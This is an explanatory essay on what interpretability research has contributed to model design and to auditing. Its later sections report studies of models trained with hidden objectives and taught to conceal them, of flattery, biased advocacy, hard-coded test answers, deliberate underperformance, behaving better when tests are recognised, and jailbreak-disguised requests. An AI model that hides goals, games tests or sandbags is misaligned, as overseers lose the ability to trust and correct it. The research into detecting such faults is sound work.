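The earlier models were transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and use attention layers to let each token draw on the ones before it. For the current token, an attention head calculates a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a key from every token so far, which gives each token i a score sᵢ. The head then outputs a weighted average of another set of lists, the values vᵢ:

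output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

The weights are positive and always add up to 1. Each layer has many heads, which can learn to look for different things.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is "Harry", an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and copies what followed, which makes "Potter" more probable. This usually takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer marks "Potter" as preceded by "Harry", and the induction head then attends to the token with that mark.

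Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads may account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without further training. In small models, removing the heads weakened this ability. In large models, the evidence was mostly that the two appeared at about the same point in training. The team also altered the architecture to test their interpretation, rather than to build a better model. The change made it easier for the heads to form, and in-context learning improved earlier too.

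### A recall test for models without attention

Attention is expensive on long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this cost by reading one token at a time and updating a memory of fixed size:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ and yₜ = C hₜ,

where x is the input, h the memory and y the output. In early versions, A, B and C stayed the same at every step. These models did well on continuous signals such as audio but worse than transformers on language.

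To find out why, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) tested small two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a sequence contains a special marker that is repeated at the end, and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the sequence is made of several pairs of tokens, and the model must give the token paired with the one repeated at the end. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2.

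| Model | Induction task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D, a state space model | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

The paper concludes that the older models could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across the sequence. H3 can do both, using one part that keeps a record of recent tokens and multiplications that compare them. A test that came partly from interpretation therefore influenced this design. But researchers could see that the older models failed this test without looking inside them, and associative recall was an established task before anyone described induction heads.

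H3 passed both tests but still did worse than a transformer on real text. *Zoology* (2023) compares 17 language models and reports that designs such as H3 were up to 2.1 perplexity points behind attention. Recall explained 82% of the gap. The researchers calculated this by separating tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text, like the second "Potter", from all other tokens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of tokens complete such a pair. On these, the model without attention has an average loss 0.41 higher than the transformer's, and on the rest its loss is 0.01 higher. The overall difference is

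0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05,

and the repeated pairs account for 0.041 of it, or 82%. An earlier version of the work, *Measuring and Improving Recall in Convolutional Language Models*, put the share at 76% on average across 14 models, so the exact figure depends on the comparison.

This calculation shows where the errors are but not what causes them. *Zoology* provides stronger evidence about the cause by changing the design. Adding a limited amount of attention, only where the input required it, closed 97.4% of the gap. The paper also introduces a harder recall task that requires several recalls at different places in one sequence. On recall, a 70-million-parameter model with attention beat a 1.4-billion-parameter model without it.

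H3's perfect scores evidently came from tasks that were too easy. Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind the study, mentions in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) that it spent weeks revising the recall task. In *Zoology (Blogpost 0)* (2023), the group warns that a model can have competitive overall perplexity and still be much worse at recall, which casts doubt on such a model as a replacement for the transformer.

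### Did induction heads lead to Mamba?

According to Orgad and colleagues, induction heads provided a mechanism for in-context learning that older state space models lacked, "directly influencing" the design of Mamba. Mamba is a state space model whose parameters B and C depend on the current token, as does the step size Δ, which controls how fast the memory changes. This lets it store some tokens and ignore others, which its designers call selection.

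*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) gives some support to the view that interpretation has shaped recent architectures. Gu and Dao say they built on intuition from two artificial tasks, selective copying and induction heads. Dao had also worked on H3, so he knew the recall tests well.

The selective copying task shows more directly why selection is needed. The model reads 4,096 tokens, in which 16 important ones are scattered among fillers, and has to reproduce those 16. If A, B and C are fixed, the model can't treat fillers differently from the rest. A simple network got 18.3% right with the old layer and 97.0% with the selective layer. Other researchers introduced this task in 2019, before the work on induction heads, as a variant of a memory test for recurrent networks.

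The form of the mechanism came from recurrent networks too. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case their layer becomes

gₜ = σ(w xₜ + b) and hₜ = (1 − gₜ) hₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ,

where w and b are learned. This is a gated average of old memory and new input, much like the LSTM cell with only a forget gate. They say they chose the formula for Δ because of this connection. They also note that a model from 2020 had already let Δ vary over time.

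Earlier designers had kept the parameters fixed partly for speed. Fixed parameters let a network process a whole sequence at once as a convolution, which is impossible with selection. Gu and Dao therefore had to write an algorithm that keeps the large memory in the fastest part of a graphics processor. Knowing about induction heads would not have solved the speed problem.

They did use induction heads as a test. They trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and then tried other lengths, with these results:

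| Sequence length | Mamba | Attention, best version | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.6% | 80.9% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 67.6% | 39.5% |
| 4,096 | 100% | 7.0% | 14.8% |
| 1,048,576 | 100% | Out of memory | 7.4% |

All three models were perfect at the training length, so Mamba's advantage was that it kept working on much longer sequences. Attention probably failed on those because of how it represented position, since it had no trouble with recall at 256 tokens.

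Gu and Dao also tested selection on ordinary text. In models with about 350 million parameters, it lowered perplexity from 10.93 to 8.71. Making only Δ depend on the input lowered it to 9.81, a larger drop than from making only B or only C do so. These ablations are better evidence for the design than the artificial tasks, because a model can do better on such a task without having lower perplexity. In one comparison, H3 scored 57.0% on selective copying and a similar design, Hyena, scored 30.1%, but Hyena had slightly lower perplexity (10.24 against 10.30). Selection made the model worse on audio waveforms.

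The claim that induction heads directly influenced Mamba is therefore too strong. Induction heads gave Mamba's designers one of two motivating tasks and a useful test, but the mechanism came mainly from older work on gates. H3 is a better example, because its designers used failures on recall tasks to decide what to add.

A small model's perfect score on the only task it was trained on also doesn't mean that Mamba recalls as well as a transformer in general use. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares Mamba's memory states at matching positions in repeated sequences. The states were very similar, which suggests that the model recognises repetition, but Mamba needed longer contexts than a transformer before induction emerged.

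Arora (2024) explains in *Just read twice* that a model with limited memory has to predict which facts it will need before it has seen the question. Putting the prompt in a better order can make this much easier without changing the architecture. For example, if the question comes before the document, the model can use it to pick out the relevant facts.

In 2024, Opher Lieber and colleagues at AI21 Labs introduced Jamba, which has both Mamba and attention layers. They reported that a pure Mamba model often failed to follow the format of the examples in its prompt, while a hybrid followed it. They looked inside the hybrid and found attention heads that behaved like induction heads, so interpretation offered an explanation for a combination that had already worked.

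### Why models attend to the first token

In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues tried to run language models on conversations of unlimited length. To save memory, a program can keep only the keys and values of recent tokens. But output quality collapsed as soon as the program deleted those of the first few tokens, even when these tokens were irrelevant to the current text.

The attention weights suggested why. Many heads put much of their weight on the first token, which Xiao and colleagues called an attention sink. The models still worked when the team replaced the opening tokens with line breaks, so the first token's meaning hardly mattered. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head's weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it.

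Suppose exp(s) is 16 for the first token and 3 and 1 for two later ones, which gives weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If the first token's value is close to zero, the head adds very little to the network. Deleting that token raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so those tokens contribute five times as much, even though they are no more relevant than before.

Xiao and colleagues kept the first few tokens in memory along with the recent ones. This remedy followed directly from the diagnosis and worked on existing models without retraining. They also trained models with a special token at the start to serve as the sink.

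Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat these like tokens, behave similarly. Also in 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues noticed bright spots in attention maps on plain parts of the background. Probes showed that these patches held less information about their own part of the image and more about the whole image. The network seemed to be using unimportant patches as storage. The team added a few blank tokens, called registers, for this purpose, and the spots disappeared from the maps. Interpretation clearly suggested this change, because the probes indicated what the network was missing.

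Designers can also give a head somewhere to put its weight without adding a token. They add a learned number b to the formula for the weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)).

If exp(b) is 16 in the example, the two later tokens get weights of 0.15 and 0.05 even when the first token is gone. The weights no longer have to add up to 1. OpenAI used such learned sinks in its 2025 gpt-oss models, and mentioned attention sinks and Evan Miller's proposal to add 1 to the denominator when describing them. So the design draws on the diagnosis, but without a comparison between otherwise identical models, it is unclear how much the design improved gpt-oss.

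### A gate that came from comparing variants

Gated attention also removes the sink, but an ablation led Qiu, Wang and colleagues to its best-known version, in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). They had studied a design that uses gates to choose among several attention components, and found that much of the benefit remained with only one component, which suggested that the gate itself was useful.

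They then compared more than 30 variants, placing gates at five points in the attention layer and changing how the gates worked. The best position was directly after the weighted average:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW),

where Y is the head's output, X is the current token's representation as it enters the layer, and W contains learned weights. If Y is (2, 4) and the gate values are (0.1, 0.5), the layer passes on (0.2, 2). A head with nothing useful to add can close its gate, so it no longer needs to put its weight on the first token.

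The main comparison used models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion were active for each token. Each model was trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Version | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| A gate for every number in the output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| Gates shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
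| A gate on the values, before averaging | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Gates that ignore the input | 5.917 | 36.4% |

Extra parameters alone do not explain the gain. The best version added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. One gate per head achieved most of the improvement with just 1.6 million added parameters.

After finding what worked, Qiu and colleagues proposed two reasons for it. First, the step that produces the values and the step that combines the heads' outputs are both linear, so without a gate between them they can do no more than a single linear step. Second, the gates were mostly close to zero, averaging 0.116 in the best version, which lets the network discard irrelevant information. Further experiments supported both reasons. Normalising each head's output, which also makes the calculation nonlinear, lowered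 perplexity to 5.847 without any gate. When the team forced the gates to stay above 0.5, perplexity was 5.900.

The table suggests that the gate's benefit did not come from removing the sink. Gating the values produced more than three-quarters of the gain in perplexity and still left nearly 30% of attention on the first token. The sink also seems to do little harm at ordinary lengths. On a long-text benchmark, models with and without gates scored 79.77 and 79.50 at 32,000 tokens, the longest length they had trained on. When the team extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the gated model scored 58.82 and the other 31.65. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models that depend on a sink adapt poorly to such an extension, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of why.

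The gate also made training more stable. In a deeper model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the maximum learning rate worsened perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195 without gates, but only from 7.288 to 7.325 with them. Developers could value this stability even if they have no interest in attention sinks.

Interpretation had earlier led researchers to propose the same kind of gate. In 2023, Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues investigated why some transformers produced extremely large internal values, which make a network hard to compress. They traced these values to attention heads that seemed to be learning to do nothing, and proposed gates as one way to make this easier. Qiu and colleagues name this as the work closest to their own. Interpretation therefore suggested gated attention as an aid to compression, and the comparison of variants showed that it also makes large language models better.

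### Canon layers and released models

In 2025, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu proposed Canon layers, which mix each token's representation with those of the few tokens just before it. Attention can also pass information between neighbouring tokens, but using it for this is wasteful because it searches the whole text. An induction head, for example, depends on an earlier layer to record which token came before each one. A Canon layer can record this with a short weighted sum.

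Allen-Zhu chose and tested Canon layers with artificial tasks that separate skills such as reasoning over several steps and recalling facts. He reported that the layers helped several architectures, including transformers. He also removed Mamba's small convolution over neighbouring tokens, which does nearly the same thing as a Canon layer, and found that much of Mamba's strength on these tasks had come from it. The evidence for Canon layers therefore comes more from controlled tests and ablation than from examining a trained network's internal features.

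The table lists some released models that use these designs.

| Design | What interpretation contributed | Examples of released models |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba layers | Part of the motivation and a recall test | AI21's Jamba and IBM's Granite 4.0, both with some attention layers |
| Register tokens | The idea for the change | Meta's DINOv3, a vision model |
| Learned sinks | The diagnosis behind the change | OpenAI's gpt-oss |
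| Gated attention | The idea in 2023; an explanation afterwards in 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-Next |
| Canon layers | Mainly tests of separate skills | Allen-Zhu's research models |

All of these models have published weights. The companies behind the strongest closed models reveal little about their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use the same designs or whether unpublished interpretation work has influenced them.

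### How other researchers cite interpretability papers

A few well-known designs can't show how often interpretation influences other research. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied this using a citation network of 185,384 papers and a survey of 138 people in language processing. They included any work that aims at a deeper understanding of language models, even studies of behaviour that don't examine a model's internals.

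Most citations of interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects, but the most influential interpretability papers were cited mostly as background, less often for their methods, and least often to compare results. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside the field, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper, according to the automatic ratings of the search engine Semantic Scholar. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability findings probably did not drive the most influential work.

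They found more influence when they started from the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Among the papers outside the field that these had strongly influenced, over 33% proposed new methods. One of their examples is methods for reducing bias that cite collections of stereotypes for testing models, where the earlier research again supplied a test.

Orgad and colleagues make a stronger claim about this study, writing that most citations do not credit changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Mosbach and colleagues sorted citations into background, methods and results, which doesn't directly measure whether a paper changed its architecture because of a finding. The stronger claim therefore needs separate evidence, even though the two papers share some authors, including Marius Mosbach.

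In the survey, 31% of respondents considered interpretability research unimportant for the engineering of large language models, the highest share for any of the five areas covered. By contrast, 72% considered it very important for work on bias. Most respondents thought that progress in language processing would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did. They may know its limits better, or they may be judging the average paper while outsiders remember the famous ones.

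These results apply more to academic research than to commercial model building. PhD students made up 41.3% of respondents, and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research. The citation network started from papers at two language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, so it could miss influential work published elsewhere, such as Olsson and colleagues' article on induction heads, which appeared on a website run by Anthropic's researchers.

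## When does interpretation beat more testing or retraining?

A developer can see a model's errors and biases in its outputs, measure them with more tests and correct them with more training. Critics of interpretation conclude that finding out how the model produces those outputs is a lot of unnecessary work.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan made a version of this argument in 2020. She argued that people usually want interpretation for some further goal, such as preventing discrimination, and can often reach that goal in other ways. A bank worried about treating women unfairly can compare its loan decisions for men and women without knowing how the model works. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued against mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from its smallest parts up. They think networks are probably too complex for this, and that years of work have produced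 little of practical use. They are more hopeful about studying broad patterns in a network's activity.

Some people object that AI is a branch of engineering, which advances through results, not theory. Potts (2025) replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that structural engineers still need models of wind. Others cite Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Potts replies that interpretation can improve a simple method without adding human knowledge to it. For example, researchers studied how transformers represented word positions and used what they learned to design schemes that work on much longer texts. Potts thinks scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough.

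He concedes much more on safety. In 2025, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, informal analysis identified the causes, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, studying the network's internals played no part.

### Testing needs a suspicion

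The usual reply to the critics is that a test detects only the problems somebody thought to look for. The bank compares men and women because it already suspects a problem there. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that opacity is especially worrying when the danger is deception, because a model could behave well in every test and differently afterwards. Potts would rely mainly on large teams of adversarial testers for now, but he would also invest in interpretation because he expects behavioural tests to fall short as models are used where the stakes are higher and opponents more determined.

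Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000. A tester who tries 1,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of hitting a bad one, and needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance. The tester also has to recognise the misbehaviour. Someone who found an internal feature connected with it might discover the problem sooner.

Critics reply that language models can now write and check 30,000 prompts, so a tester no longer needs to suspect a specific problem. Interpretation can also miss problems that nobody suspects, as Adebayo and colleagues found when they planted a blur in their images. Establishing which approach finds or fixes more problems therefore requires experiments.

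### Prompting against steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a language model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Another language model wrote the training examples, 144 per concept, and a third rated the answers from 0 to 2 on three things: whether the concept was there (c), whether the answer followed the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The score was the harmonic mean,

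3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a single 0 brings the score to 0. A method therefore can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question.

The team also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in text. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | How it works | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
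| Prompting | Ask the model for the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Train small edits to the model's activity | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | Retrain all the weights | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | Train a small set of added weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | Train one direction to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtract average activity without the concept from average activity with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
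| Sparse autoencoder | Use the feature whose label matches the concept | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | Use the direction that best classifies examples | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was far better at steering than the other methods. The gap was larger on the bigger model, which suggests that improving models won't be enough to close it. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that reveals a concept may be of little use for controlling it.

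LoReFT blurs the line between ordinary training and interpretation. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, but Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability findings inspired the approach behind it. The detection task was also rather easy. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.914, partly because it could exploit patterns typical of the language model that wrote the examples.

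The sparse autoencoders may have done badly because of their labels. A language model had named each feature, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such names often describe single words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag. Steering with the 50 best matches from each site came close to LoRA's score but remained below prompting.

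This shows that some features steer well when they are labelled correctly. It doesn't show that an autoencoder contains a feature for whatever concept a developer needs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches and Wu and colleagues started from a fixed list. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it useful mainly in research, where it can confirm that a feature has the effect its label describes.

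Prompting also has an advantage in this comparison because developers train these models to follow instructions. But a developer who wants to remove a fault may have no instruction that works. The natural comparison is then with retraining. When balanced data were available, retraining the profession classifier worked as well as removing features from it.

### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

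A monitoring tool has to detect harmful requests, including kinds it wasn't trained on. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this task to decide whether sparse autoencoders were worth further investment. They reasoned that if autoencoders were going to be useful for ambitious goals, they should already allow researchers to do something that simpler tools did not.

The team trained classifiers on the activity of Gemma 2 9B to tell whether a user intended harm. To make this harder, they disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. They also created harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous-sounding text contained. The final test used other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that the classifiers had not seen.

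A linear probe with access to all of the layer's activity was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the new material. The researchers had expected autoencoders to do well there, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features seemed less likely to pick up accidental cues. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, and they did well on similar examples, but they were clearly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

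This was partly because the autoencoders lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, the probe's AUC on the new material fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

A linear probe also reads the model's internal activity, so this result doesn't show that behavioural testing is better. The probe beat a more elaborate internal method, but on a task for which people had labelled examples.

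The autoencoders did help to reveal a shortcut that nobody was looking for in an early version of the dataset. Harmless prompts included questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. The researchers noticed this only because one of the best features responded to question marks. They removed the difference before running the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the discovery.

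But a simpler method might have found the shortcut too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results at spotting shortcuts and poor data without autoencoders, for example by looking at the texts to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly. Autoencoders did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent gain. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team says it was repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once it found a strong baseline.

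Smith and colleagues deprioritised autoencoder research after this work and similar failures elsewhere. They still expected autoencoders to be useful for investigating mysterious behaviour, and they admitted that failure on one task is weak evidence about others. Harmful intent may depend on so many judgements that even a perfect autoencoder would have no single feature for it.

### An audit for a hidden objective

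Audits test more directly whether people can find unknown faults. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a language model and asked teams to discover what it was. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they trained the model on 52 false claims about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. Further training then taught the model to hide these biases.

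*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered that the model was trying to please reward models. But four teams and one model are too few to show which tools usually help, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer. In another audit from 2025, testers who could use only a model's inputs and outputs couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed.

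*Diff Mining* describes a method that falls between testing a model and looking inside it. The method compares a model's scores for possible next words before and after fine-tuning. Applied to Marks and colleagues' model, it surfaced "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and many other words connected with the planted claims. "AI" also ranked high, which pointed to the claims' common theme. The researchers could match "chocolate" to a list of claims they already had, but an auditor would have to work out what it meant. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the suspicious training, which outsiders often don't have.

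### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then used one of two kinds of further training to make the model conceal it. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

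The agent ran on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Let the model continue raw text, from many generated openings | No | 58.0% |
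| Let the model write the user's messages, in many generated settings | No | 53.2% |
| Force the first words of the answer, with many generated openings | No | 51.6% |
| Read transcripts from another automated audit | No | 30.9% |
| Steer the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second language model to generate a wide variety of inputs. When the agent had to think of the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat. This supports the critics, because many varied tests can partly make up for not having a specific suspicion.

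Internal tools helped the agent on models trained with documents and the weaker kind of concealment training, where its average success rate was 46.9% with the five internal tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models given the stronger concealment training, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts when it only chatted with the model, and in 8 when it also used a sparse autoencoder, which had features related to regulation and criticism of government. With generated text openings, which need no access to the model's internals, it succeeded in 15.

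Behavioural tools worked best overall, mostly because of strong results on models trained on documents. These models tend to reproduce such documents when continuing raw text. On the hardest cases, models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These figures also depend on how well the agent used its tools. When a model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same evidence.

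### Does a planted fault resemble a real one?

The way researchers plant a fault in a model can favour one kind of tool. Training on a narrow set of examples may leave an unusually clear trace in the model's activity, which makes internal tools look better than they would on faults from ordinary training. It can also damage the model's ability to explain itself, which puts behavioural tools at a disadvantage.

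*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives an example of such damage. Earlier researchers had trained models to follow a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car and to answer with a single "yes" or "no". When an auditor asked one of these models for its reasons, it gave none. In a separate collection of 19 models with planted quirks, a tool that translates a middle layer's activity into words revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Damaged test models may therefore make some internal tools look worse too.

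Wang and colleagues then built medical models with fewer unintended side effects. Each had one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, recommending more aggressive treatment for young patients, or recommending lower doses for Asian patients. In audits of 163 such models, all three internal tools helped an AI auditor find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the auditor worse at finding the age bias.

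Ordinary questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (the correlation was 0.79). An auditor can find such a bias by reading the reasoning. Internal tools can add more when the reasoning omits the bias, if they can still detect it.

### Interpretation in a company's own audit

In a real audit, a model that recognises it is being tested may behave well for that reason, and behaviour alone can hardly distinguish it from a model that always behaves well. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the model's safety tests, describes an experiment on this problem. Researchers found and suppressed internal features linked to recognising artificial situations. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

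This is a better case for interpretation than most of the benchmarks because it addressed a doubt about the tests themselves. But it's one company's account of its own model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment without the weights. Testers could also work on the problem without looking inside the model, by making their scenarios harder to distinguish from real use.

### What should the research aim for?

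Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these results. In 2025, Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies of probes, and his colleagues argued for a "pragmatic" approach. They want researchers to choose specific problems and measure progress on proxy tasks, smaller tasks that stand in for the eventual goal, such as detecting harmful requests. David Bau defended curiosity in a reply the same year. He thinks nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful, so judging them by today's tasks could end promising work too early.

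Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research is valuable but want the field as a whole to keep track of what its findings allow people to do. They argue that a method for controlling a model should compete with prompting and fine-tuning, not only with other interpretability methods, and that it should work on other models and leave unrelated abilities intact. They also disagree with people who consider safety the only proper aim of interpretability and worry that the same findings will make models more capable. Potts likewise advises the field to diversify away from safety.

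Nanda and Bau disagree partly about whether success on a proxy task predicts later usefulness. Researchers could check this by following methods for several years, including those that failed the early tasks. If the failures turned out to be useful about as often as the successes, Bau's case would be much stronger. Potts mentions number theory, which seemed irrelevant until modern encryption relied on it, but he chose fields that eventually became useful, so his examples can't show how often curiosity leads to something useful.

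Testing the critics' claim that behavioural testing is enough would take a different experiment. Researchers could randomly assign auditors of similar skill to two groups with the same time and computing budget, and give only one group access to the models' internals. The models should have faults that arose in ordinary training, and false alarms should count against a group. If both groups did equally well, money spent on interpretation would be better spent on testing. If the group with access kept finding serious faults that the other missed, behavioural testing would not be enough.

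Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, and judges would probably confirm each reported fault by looking at the model's behaviour. They might then reject a correct warning about something the model does only in rare circumstances. To reduce this problem, both groups could record their predictions before the model's release, and the judges could compare them with the failures users later report.
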